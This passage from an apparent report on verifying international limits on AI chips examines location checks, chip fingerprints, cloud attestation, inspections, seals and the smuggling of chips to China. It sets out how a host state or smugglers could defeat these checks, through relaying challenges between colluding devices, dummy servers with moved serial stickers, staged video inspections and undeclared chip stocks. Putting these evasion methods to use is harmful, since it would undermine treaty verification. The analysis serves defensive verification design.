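An example with two landmarks 300 km apart shows how the cheating works. A device claims to be halfway between them. Each landmark sends a random number at the same moment, and the numbers, travelling at the speed of light, reach the midpoint after 0.5 milliseconds. An honest device there would combine them into an answer, which would reach both landmarks 1 millisecond after the numbers were sent.

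Now suppose one cheat is 50 km from the left landmark and another is 50 km from the right, with nobody in the middle. Each copies the number from its nearer landmark and lets the original travel on to its partner. The right landmark's number reaches the left-hand cheat after 0.83 milliseconds. That cheat now has both numbers, computes the answer and sends it to the left landmark, where it arrives after exactly 1 millisecond. The right-hand cheat does the same on its side, so the timing at either landmark doesn't reveal that the middle is empty.

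Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010), in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, point out that codes based on hard mathematical problems don't help. The cheats only copy messages, pass them on and do the same calculation as an honest device, none of which requires breaking a code.

Chandran and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the cheats can't store or retrieve all the information the landmarks send. Buhrman and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, later called this assumption "relatively hard to justify in practice". It is even harder to justify against a state with data centres full of storage.

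A secret key is a more practical way around the theorem. *Quantum Tagging* (2010) notes that a device can prove its position securely if it contains private data that adversaries can't access. In the example, both cheats could work out the answer because it required no secret. If the answer must be signed with a key that exists in only one chip, neither cheat can produce it without that chip, so the ordinary timed check doesn't contradict the theorem. But once both cheats have a copy of the key, Chandran and colleagues' proof that the verifier can't succeed applies again.

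A host state would rarely need two cheats on either side of an empty hall, because it can put a single stand-in inside the hall. The theorem is still useful to treaty negotiators. It shows that no arrangement of landmarks or way of combining their readings can make up for a copied key, so there is no point in waiting for a better one.

### Quantum position verification

The two cheaters succeed because they can keep a copy of a message and also send it on. Quantum physics forbids this for some messages. A single particle of light can carry a bit that nobody can copy, and only someone who knows which of several measurements to make can read it reliably.

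In the simplest scheme, one verifier sends the particle and the other sends the choice of measurement, timed so that both arrive together at the claimed position. An honest device measures the particle and reports the result to both verifiers. A cheat who catches the particle early doesn't yet know how to measure it, and can't both keep it and forward it to a partner. Buhrman and colleagues proved that such cheats pass a round at most about 89% of the time, so they would pass 100 rounds in a row at most about once in 115,000 attempts.

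The proof assumes that the cheats don't share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked even when the particles are far apart. Buhrman and colleagues also proved that cheats with enough shared entanglement can break any quantum scheme. The amount needed may be enormous, and entanglement is hard to store, so researchers look for schemes that an honest device can run with simple equipment but a cheat can break only with an impractical amount of entanglement.

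Two recent experiments have done this over short distances. In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed two verifiers 195 metres apart and ran their protocol 335 times over two days, for two or four minutes each time. They confined the device to a volume about 4.5 times smaller than a non-quantum protocol with the same delays could. Their method tests the results for signs of genuine entanglement, so the verifiers don't have to trust the quantum equipment, but they must trust the clocks and recording devices. The security proof for the experiment covers only cheats who share almost no entanglement before each trial. They also prove that longer challenges would protect against cheats who share much more entanglement.

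Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, used commercially available parts to verify a device about 60 metres away. The test took about 260,000 rounds and just under 22 minutes of data collection. They set it to give a cheat at most a 1% chance of passing, assuming the cheat uses the same independent attack in every round and has limited opportunities to compute the function that selects the measurement. Security against all the attacks covered in the paper would take about 500 million rounds, or roughly a month of data collection at the same speed. They expect faster equipment to cut that time to about a second.

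Optical fibre loses more particles over longer distances, and many schemes become insecure if too many are lost. Kon and colleagues calculate that the equipment Kavuri and colleagues used could reach at most 6 km, and that their own design could exceed 100 km with better fibre. Escolà-Farràs, Škorić and Speelman (2026), in *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution*, prove that one protocol stays secure however many particles the fibre loses, provided that the error rate stays below 3.7% and the cheats share only limited entanglement.

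Kon and colleagues mention treaty verification as a possible use, but even a perfect quantum test wouldn't show where the AI chips are. Kavuri and colleagues say that passing their test certifies that somebody is operating a quantum device in the target region, so a host state could put a quantum device in the declared hall and take the AI chips away. The quantum test removes the need for a secret key, but the key also connected the response to a particular chip. Restoring that connection would require attaching the quantum equipment to the chip in a way the state couldn't undo. The verifiers would also need equipment within fibre range of the hall, which for most sites means on the host state's territory.

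### Fingerprints instead of keys

A verifier could also try to recognise the chip by a fingerprint that comes from small manufacturing differences, which Tee and Happel use instead of a key. Their test makes a chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. A random number from the verifier, called a seed, determines which parts of each unit take part and how long each waits before racing, so every seed produces a different fingerprint.

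Before the chips are sold, someone has to run the test on each one with many seeds and record the fingerprints. The verifier can later send one of these seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud marketplace and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

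These are good results for a first attempt, but an inventory of 10,000 chips would be far more demanding. At an error rate of 1.2%, each full check would produce about 120 false mismatches. Even the paired result is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, or 150 mismatches. Tee and Happel say the method still needs tests on more chips, and on chips that have been moved, restarted or run at different temperatures.

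*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* offers some evidence that chip fingerprints can be stable. One chip's pattern of memory delays hardly changed during six hours at full load. Fingerprints also distinguished two chips with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different models. The paper relies on earlier research for the claim that fingerprints can distinguish chips of the same model.

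To check a chip once a day for five years without repeating a seed, the verifier would also need a record of the chip's answers to about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, the first registration would take almost 12 hours per chip. The list of seeds would have to stay secret, because a state that obtained it could collect all the answers in advance and then move the chip. Chips that the host state already owns would have to be registered on its territory, where the inspectors would need to be sure which chip they were testing.

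If nobody can simulate a chip's fingerprint, a small computer with a stolen key can't stand in for the chip. Tee and Happel haven't yet tested whether such simulation is possible. They suggest developing many different fingerprint tests, so that a cheat who learned to fake one might still be caught by the others.

A relay is the more immediate problem, because the test is so slow that even a 1% variation in its duration would mask the delay from thousands of kilometres of fibre. In the case at the start of this section, a device in the declared hall could forward the seed to the real chip 400 km away and return a genuine fingerprint only 4 milliseconds late. The hidden chip would have to interrupt its work for only three seconds.

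*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* argues that a fingerprint defeats relays because a proxy can't reproduce the timing pattern of the registered chip. But a proxy doesn't need to reproduce the pattern if it can pass the job to the registered chip and wait for the result.

Using a key and a fingerprint together doesn't solve this either, because the stand-in can answer the quick challenge with its copied key and relay the slow fingerprint challenge to the real chip. The verifier needs a single test that is quick and impossible to copy. If a fingerprint took one millisecond and its running time varied by 1%, that would hide only about 1 km of fibre, though a cheat who could speed up the calculation could hide a longer distance. Tee and Happel's test gets its accuracy by repeating the race many times, so shortening it that much would probably make the chips harder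 to tell apart. For now, a fingerprint is better evidence that a particular chip still exists than of where it is.

### Proof of Cloud and whom it trusts

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar trick on rented servers. A customer often rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on part of a real one. Some processors can protect a virtual machine's memory and sign a report on the software it is running, but the report doesn't say where the processor is. An operator could run the customer's program on a machine at home, where physical attacks are easy, and use evidence from a machine in a reputable data centre to make the home machine look safe. Rezabek and colleagues call this a proxy attack.

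Their defence uses a second security chip on the server, called a trusted platform module, whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. The customer sends a random number and gets back two signed reports, one from the processor and one from the security module. The processor's report includes a digest of the key that must sign the other report. If the operator borrows a report from another server, the keys won't match. In the more secure version, the signing key also stops working if someone changes the server's underlying software.

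Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors. They also proved that the scheme resists an attacker who controls all the software on the server and all the messages passing through it, but never touches the hardware.

The scheme shows that the program is running on a server the cloud provider has certified. It doesn't measure the server's location, and relies on the provider to keep it in its data centre. The customer therefore has to trust the provider to guard the building and issue honest certificates, and the makers of the processor and security module to protect their keys. Rezabek and colleagues assume there is no physical tampering, certificate fraud or supply-chain compromise. They think this is reasonable because a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

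None of these assumptions is safe against a host state. It can enter the building, put pressure on the provider and compensate it for any lost business. If the state owns the provider, the same government may be making the claim and signing the certificate that supports it.

Combining this scheme with confidential computing is also circular. Chuang and colleagues recommend location checks to defend against key extraction, because an attacker cannot reach a processor in a trustworthy data centre. But a treaty verifier would be using the processor's key to find out whether the data centre is trustworthy.

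Parts of the design could still be useful. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public log of the keys in use, so that anyone can spot duplicates. A log of every certificate a chip designer issues could similarly reveal a second key for the same chip, making it harder for a government to have stand-ins certified in secret. But it wouldn't reveal a copy of the original key.

They also suggest that a trusted authority could certify hardware outside the cloud, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion. Under a treaty, that authority would have to be independent of the host state, and its inspectors would need to see the machine before certifying it.

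## Control of the site: inspections, seals and equipment neither side trusts

The fourth premise is that inspectors saw the right hardware in person and that nobody has opened or swapped it since. Sealed landmarks, recorded keys and chip fingerprints all depend on this premise. A host state threatens both conditions because it decides when inspectors arrive, which rooms they can enter and who escorts them.

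A good on-site visit proves only that, at a certain hour, the rooms inspectors entered contained objects with certain identifiers, and that the ones they tested worked. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors read the documents first, then compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with official records. They add that a visit can be useful even without an accurate list. If a building plainly couldn't hold the very large number of chips that should be there, somebody has probably broken the rules.

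Electricity supply gives a rough version of that check. Ten thousand H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers can draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, so a warehouse with a 1-megawatt connection can't be running them.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York accused three men of conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

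The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how servers allegedly reached China. A Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

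Company-1 then had to show auditors servers it no longer had. Prosecutors say the men staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where the firm supposedly kept its purchases. Super Micro's own auditors inspected one such warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same dummies reappeared in December for a Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add, citing the indictment, that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

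*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts that Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

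Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. On 8 December they unsealed a new indictment, adding a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleging that some of the diversion was on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. The accusations against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain unproven.

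Inspectors would have exposed the non-working replicas by asking to have one plugged in. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether equipment runs and to look for signs that somebody has moved the stickers. They suggest using serial numbers only for screening, and confirming a chip's identity with a signed response once it is powered on. Boxed servers can't produce that response, so a treaty would need to limit how long declared chips may stay in storage, or let inspectors pick any box and have its contents switched on in front of them.

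The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the dummies. If a state had organised the deception, it would own those recordings, and no prosecutor could seize them.

### What a state could add

A state could make its dummies more convincing by filling each one with fans, heaters and a small computer that holds a copied device key. The dummy would then hum, draw power and answer timed challenges correctly. To expose it, an inspector has to give it work that a small computer can't do.

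To test whether a server contains the real chips, an inspector might disconnect it from the network, so that it can't pass the job to chips elsewhere, and have it multiply very large tables of numbers. This task takes much longer to do than to check. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 2 × 10^18 operations in ten minutes. A fake server that managed 10^13 operations a second would need more than two days.

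The state can also issue genuine documents instead of relying on forgeries. Company-1 allegedly needed false leases, but a government can have a ministry register real ones, along with matching customs and electricity records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone who meets the inspectors against a list submitted in advance. That would expose a smuggler posing as a lawyer's assistant, but a state could send an intelligence officer who really is a licensed lawyer.

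Control over when inspections happen may help the state most. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which together weigh about 160 tonnes. If 20 crews each needed half an hour to install a server, they could fill an empty hall in about 31 hours, plus driving time. The state could easily do this with a week's notice of an inspection, but not with an hour's. It could also show inspectors the same chips twice by moving them from one declared hall to another between visits, unless inspectors went to both halls at once or sealed the first before leaving.

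Arms control treaties already use short-notice inspections to make it harder for a host to move equipment before inspectors arrive. Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they had arrived in the country. The host then had an hour to stop moving missiles and launchers there. This approach transfers well to data halls because servers are bulky and slow to install. The Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements normally requires 24 hours' notice of a visit, but it goes further than New START by letting inspectors who are already at a site ask to see another building there on two hours' notice.

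Short-notice inspections only work if the host state lets inspectors in promptly. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah while trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment drove away. Soldiers fired warning shots when the inspectors photographed the convoy. The photographs were damning because the equipment was distinctive and the inspectors recognized it, whereas a convoy of AI servers would look like any other delivery.

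Iraq also shows that inspectors can regularly visit declared buildings and still miss secret work elsewhere in the country. Before the 1991 war, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, where Iraq was doing secret weapons work in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to a mechanical, facility-by-facility approach. The IAEA later began to judge each state's nuclear activities as a whole, using much more varied information. Inspectors under a treaty on AI chips would need to assess the whole country in the same way, since even perfect checks of the declared halls reveal nothing about secret sites.

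### Seals, gates and cameras

A seal is supposed to show whether anyone has opened something since the last visit. For decades the IAEA has used a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Technicians photograph the unique scratches inside each cap before issuing it, and check them against the photograph after an inspector brings the cap back. Someone trying to defeat the seal has to reproduce the scratches or remove the wire without damaging the cap.

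Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated 94 kinds of security seal using cheap and simple methods. This takes practice, which a host state can get in private. Inspectors can change the type of seal without warning and take some seals home to examine more closely, but they should still treat an intact seal as only moderate evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

Seals also suit nuclear fuel better than computers, because a cask of spent fuel can stay shut for years while servers need repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips would need 45 replacements a year, or about one every eight days. Fans, drives and cables fail too. Each repair gives the host a legitimate reason to break a seal and an opportunity to swap a chip. Inspectors living near the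 hall could watch the repairs, or the host could leave failed servers sealed until the next visit and accept a small loss of computing power.

Tags have a similar limitation. A tag on a server's case can be hard to copy, but it identifies only the case, not the chips inside. Tagging the chip itself is more useful, but the cooler usually covers the chip, so someone would have to take the machine apart to read the tag.

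Inspectors who watch a site's exits don't need to open the equipment inside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. A data hall with one guarded loading dock could be monitored in much the same way. But an AI chip, unlike a missile, fits in a suitcase, so inspectors would have to scan people's bags as well as trucks. They would also have to check what comes in, because someone could bring in dummies to replace the chips they remove.

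Cameras can cover the racks between visits, but somebody has to collect the recordings. In June 2021, an attack damaged a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made centrifuge parts. It destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there, and when Iran handed over the remains, the recording was missing. The agency could no longer say what had happened in the workshop during that period. Live transmission would have saved the footage up to the attack, but a host state can cut the link.

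### Can video replace a visit?

Video inspections cost less than visits, and hosts may find them easier to accept. Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds. Fixed cameras can film the racks continuously, or staff can carry a camera through the hall while an auditor tells them where to go and which server to open. The auditor can also ask the staff to hold up a code or do something unscripted, so that they can't play an old recording.

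AI-generated video could replace a camera's live feed. To prevent this, Avellar and Grunewald would give each camera its own cryptographic certificate and have it sign the time and place into its footage. They also suggest laser scanners, like those developed for nuclear storage, that detect movement across a virtual fence around the guarded items. A forger would then have to fake matching data from both the cameras and the scanners. The public cannot buy the cameras the IAEA uses, so export inspectors would have to settle for commercial models.

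A state could fake a video inspection without synthetic video by building a duplicate hall, putting the cameras there and filming real staff opening real racks. Staff could carry out every unscripted request. The signatures would be valid because they identify only the camera, while its location is established by satellite signals that the state can fake. The state could also leave an untampered camera in place and replace the chips behind the front panels.

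The verifier can make the first of these tricks harder by fixing the cameras in place during a visit, surveying their positions and timing their signed answers from a nearby landmark server. Countering the second requires looking inside the machines. She could ask staff to move a randomly chosen server to a bench under the camera, open it and run the multiplication test with the network cable unplugged and in view. That would be good evidence from a company, but from a state it would still leave doubts about hidden cables and wireless links, which an inspector in the room could search for.

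### Calling a chip in

In a random return request, inspectors have a chip sent to them instead of visiting the site. Avellar and Grunewald think such requests would cause operators little disruption, because data centres already replace failed chips and officials could lend a spare while they examine the original. Staff at the receiving office would need training to spot replicas and chips carrying another chip's serial number. A signed answer from the chip on arrival would help them detect both.

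A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a chip smuggled to China could be flown back to Malaysia well within the proposed deadline of 24 to 48 hours. But the smuggler would have to remove it from a working server and get it past two sets of customs officers, perhaps repeatedly. Avellar and Grunewald would also require a well-known courier, so that there is a record of where the parcel was sent from.

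A state that hides chips inside its own borders avoids the customs checks, and even a truck may be fast enough to meet the deadline. The state could return a chip to the declared hall before the courier collects it, and the record of the collection would be accurate.

A request to return a chip for inspection is much stronger when combined with a timed check. The verifier challenges the chip from a nearby landmark in the same second that she asks for its return. A missing chip fails the check within milliseconds, and flying it back later doesn't change that result. When the chip reaches the inspectors, they confirm that it is a real AI chip and that it holds the key used to answer the challenge.

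If the state has copied that key, however, a stand-in can answer the challenge while the real chip is on its way to the airport. The delivered chip passes too, because it is genuine and holds the right key. The two checks therefore catch a state that has moved chips but can't copy their keys, and one that has copied keys but can't produce the original chips, perhaps because it destroyed them in the laboratory. They miss a state that can both copy the keys and produce the original chips.

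A much shorter deadline would help. If inspectors waited at the hall's gate and staff had 30 minutes to hand over the chip, including 10 to remove it, a van averaging 80 km an hour could bring it from only about 27 km away. A helicopter flying at 250 km an hour might bring it from 83 km away. Letting inspectors walk to the rack and watch the removal would reduce that distance to zero, and a country that allowed this would have little need for return requests.

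### Why each side fears the other's equipment

Most of these remedies put a device in the hall. If the host state supplies the camera or landmark, the verifier will worry that it reports false data. The host will worry that a device supplied by the verifier could be used to spy on the work in the hall or shut the chips down.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for sale in China under American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. In a blog post days later, its chief security officer also denied that the chips contained kill switches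 or spyware, and argued that building them in would help hackers.

Beijing had commercial and political reasons to embarrass Nvidia, and it published no evidence of a backdoor. But the general fear has some basis. That August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought might end up in China. The trackers were separate devices, which is consistent with what Nvidia said about its chips, but that would only slightly reassure a Chinese buyer.

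A host state may fear that inspectors' equipment will be used against it. In the 1990s, the UN Special Commission, which was dismantling Iraq's banned weapons programmes, put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to check for banned activity. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the commission's camera network as cover for equipment that eavesdropped on the Iraqi military. After the attack at Karaj, Iran said it was investigating whether saboteurs had hacked the IAEA's cameras. The agency's head dismissed the idea, but Iran kept replacement cameras out for months. A cheating state could use such fears as another excuse for refusing inspection.

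### Proving that a chip hides nothing

Nvidia could not have ended the dispute by opening its files to the Chinese regulator. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a hidden function might use a few hundred of them. Even if inspectors understood every line of the design, they would still have to show that the factory built the chip exactly to that design.

Testing the finished chip doesn't rule out a hidden function, because the function can stay inactive until it receives a particular number. If that number has 64 bits, a tester who tried a billion possibilities a second might need 585 years to find it. A longer number would make the search infeasible.

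Taking the chip apart reveals more, but it destroys the chip and may still miss something. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could sabotage a random-number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. The wiring and layout stayed the same, and the altered circuit passed its built-in self-test while producing numbers that an attacker could guess. Later work showed that a suitable electron microscope technique can detect such changes. Applying it to every relevant transistor of a modern AI chip would be much harder, and the result would cover only the chip examined, not those installed in the data center.

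Even if the hardware is clean, a firmware update can add a function that wasn't there during the inspection. Both sides therefore need to review each new version. Refusing updates would leave known weaknesses in place.

### Three ways to work without trust

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds a chip with sensors, often a mesh of fine wires, and erases the secret keys inside if someone breaks in. Banks already protect some of their keys this way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a secure processor, which could sign answers to location checks for the AI chip next to it. The enclosure helps the verifier by guarding against both copying keys and swapping hardware between visits.

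An AI chip is hard to enclose because it gives off 700 watts or more of heat, and the cooling has to pass through the barrier. Enclosures also have a mixed record. In 2008, researchers at the University of Cambridge accessed card data inside two certified payment terminals, in one case with a bent paper clip. A state could practice on hundreds of enclosures. Enclosures can also erase their keys by accident. If one in a thousand did so each year, a hall of 10,000 chips would lose ten chips' identities a year, and a state could hide a few real break-ins among them.

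The host worries that the enclosure could become a kill switch. Designers can reduce that fear by letting the chip keep computing after the keys are gone and lose only its ability to prove where it is. But one side must still make the secure processor inside, and the other can't fully inspect it.

Random selection is another way to address that suspicion. For example, a verifier who needs ten landmark servers in the hall delivers 30 identical ones, and the host picks ten to install and can take apart any of the others. If the host supplies the equipment, the verifier picks. The supplier can't send a clean device to the laboratory and a rigged one to the hall, because it doesn't know in advance which will go where. In December 2021, the IAEA agreed to a simpler arrangement with Iran, letting Iranian security officials examine a sample camera before the agency reinstalled cameras at Karaj.

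Random selection works best for cheap, simple devices. Taking apart 100 H100s would cost about $3 million, a small fraction of the price of a 10,000-chip hall, but nobody could be sure of finding what the other side had hidden. The method exposes differences between devices well, but it often misses a flaw that all of them share. The parties also have to guard the chosen devices from the moment of selection, or someone could swap in a rigged one on the way to the hall.

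If each side has its own device, neither has to trust the other's. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, sends the same light signal to two landmark servers, one belonging to each side. Both servers measure the chip's answer, and the result counts only if their measurements agree. Inspectors from both countries can examine the splitter far more easily than a processor, and they can replace it if either side has doubts.

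The host's device can also check every report the verifier's device sends out. It blocks any that don't match the agreed format and releases the rest on a fixed schedule, so that the verifier's device can't signal through its timing. The parties can use a type of signature that has only one valid value for each message, so that the verifier's device can't hide data in its choice of signature.

The host may also distrust incoming challenges. Each contains an unpredictable number from the verifier, and if the verifier's side also designed the chip, the host may fear that one of those numbers will activate a hidden function. The host's device could combine the number with a secret one of its own, using a hash function (a calculation that scrambles its input so that nobody can control the result). The chip would sign the combination, and the host would then reveal its number so that the verifier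 could check the signature. The verifier could no longer choose what reached the chip, though the host still couldn't predict it. If the mixing took a microsecond, a cheating host could keep the chip at most 150 metres farther away and still pass.

Duplicate devices have two weaknesses. When their readings disagree, there is no way to tell from the readings alone which side is lying, so a host that wants to stall can make its own device report a fault every week. A third device from a neutral country would help settle such disputes. The verifier's device also sits in the host's building, and if the host breaks into it without leaving a trace, both devices will give the same false reading. The verifier's device therefore still needs seals, cameras and visits from people who know how they left it.

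Duplicates and random selection suit landmarks, cameras and scanners at the gate, which engineers could build from ordinary parts. Neither method makes the AI chip's own key harder to copy. Of the three methods, only the enclosure is meant to do that, and it will take the longest to develop.

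## Undeclared chips and chips used from afar

The fifth premise is that the declared chips are the only ones that matter, and that their location determines who can use them. Every check described so far starts from an entry in the chip registry. If a host state has 5,000 chips that it never registered, the verifier has no key to challenge and no hall to visit, while the declared chips continue to pass their checks. The state could also rent chips in another country and leave its own untouched.

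### Where a hidden stock could come from

The easiest chips to hide are those the state already has when the agreement begins. The verifier compares all later figures with the state's first declaration, so a chip left out at the start never shows up as missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's legal imports of the H20 at almost $18 billion, with as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. If China declared 98% of them, the other 2% would have the computing power of 4,400 H100s. Nvidia's sales records would help the verifier find these chips, but would help less if the chips had changed owners since the sale. The United States could hide chips in the same way, and it has far more of them.

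Smuggled chips are harder to trace because their paperwork lists them in another country. China could declare them, since selling them inside China is legal. If it left them out of its declaration, no honestly kept record abroad would contradict it.

A state can also report working chips as broken. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a state with a million declared chips would scrap about 4,500 a year. If it reported 10,000 as broken, it could move 5,500 working chips to a hidden hall every year. It could hide more when owners retire a whole generation at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. A stricter rule would hold the state accountable for every chip until inspectors had its remains.

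A state may also make its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. But 4% would still be the equivalent of 40,000 H100s for every million that Nvidia makes. China also controls its own factories' records.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

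Epoch AI combines two calculations to estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

One estimate, from Epoch AI, covers chips that left legal channels. It adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for allegations that may be false and for undiscovered smuggling. Nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from the Super Micro case and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the rest went to China.

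The share of smuggling that is detected is largely a guess. Epoch AI uses a middle value of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80% (a note to the same report gives 10% to 60%). If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of 2 million, and a rate of 80% would imply 250,000.

The other calculation starts from the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The middle estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

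The two studies agree, but they don't independently confirm each other. Both rely heavily on press investigations, so they could share the same errors, and the black-market calculation borrows much of its structure from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Averaging their estimates also produces a narrower range than either gives alone.

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It simulated two routes, one in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers and another in which smugglers set up real cloud companies that order large quantities and send on a portion. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS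 (2026), a research group in Washington, adds university purchases to the known routes.

Customs records can also provide evidence of undeclared chips. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison worked because China published figures that didn't match Malaysia's, but a government hiding chips from a treaty verifier could first change its figures to match.

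For a verifier, the uncertainty in these estimates matters more than their central values. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 250 hidden clusters of 5,000 chips each.

### Why a few thousand chips matter

Whether 5,000 hidden chips are a serious problem depends on what the treaty forbids. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 operations, which 5,000 H100s would reach in about six days and 1,000 would reach in about 29 days. The draft's cap of 16 unmonitored chips is consistent with that limit, because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach it. A treaty that forbade only runs above 10^26 operations could tolerate more hidden chips, since 5,000 would take about 19 months to reach that limit.

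Better algorithms make a hidden stock of chips more useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year.

A state could also spread its chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, working as one cluster of 100,000. They think a state determined to cheat would do this even if it cost 30% more than using a single site. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. If chips keep doing 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, a site with the same computing power will need less than 1 megawatt four years later.

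Spreading a training run across sites is difficult because the chips normally share their results after every step, which takes very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before exchanging a summary of what changed. In January 2025, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach to train models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They got similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

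The start-up Prime Intellect had already trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold but only 6% of its limit. In May 2025 the company released a 32-billion-parameter model, having run the last stage of its training on computers around the world.

These projects were much smaller than frontier training runs, but they also had to use the public internet. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with its own fibre so that they could work on the same training run. A host state that controls its country's cables is closer to Microsoft's position than to Prime Intellect's. Running 100 secret sites would still be much harder than running five, because each site needs power, repairs and staff who keep it secret.

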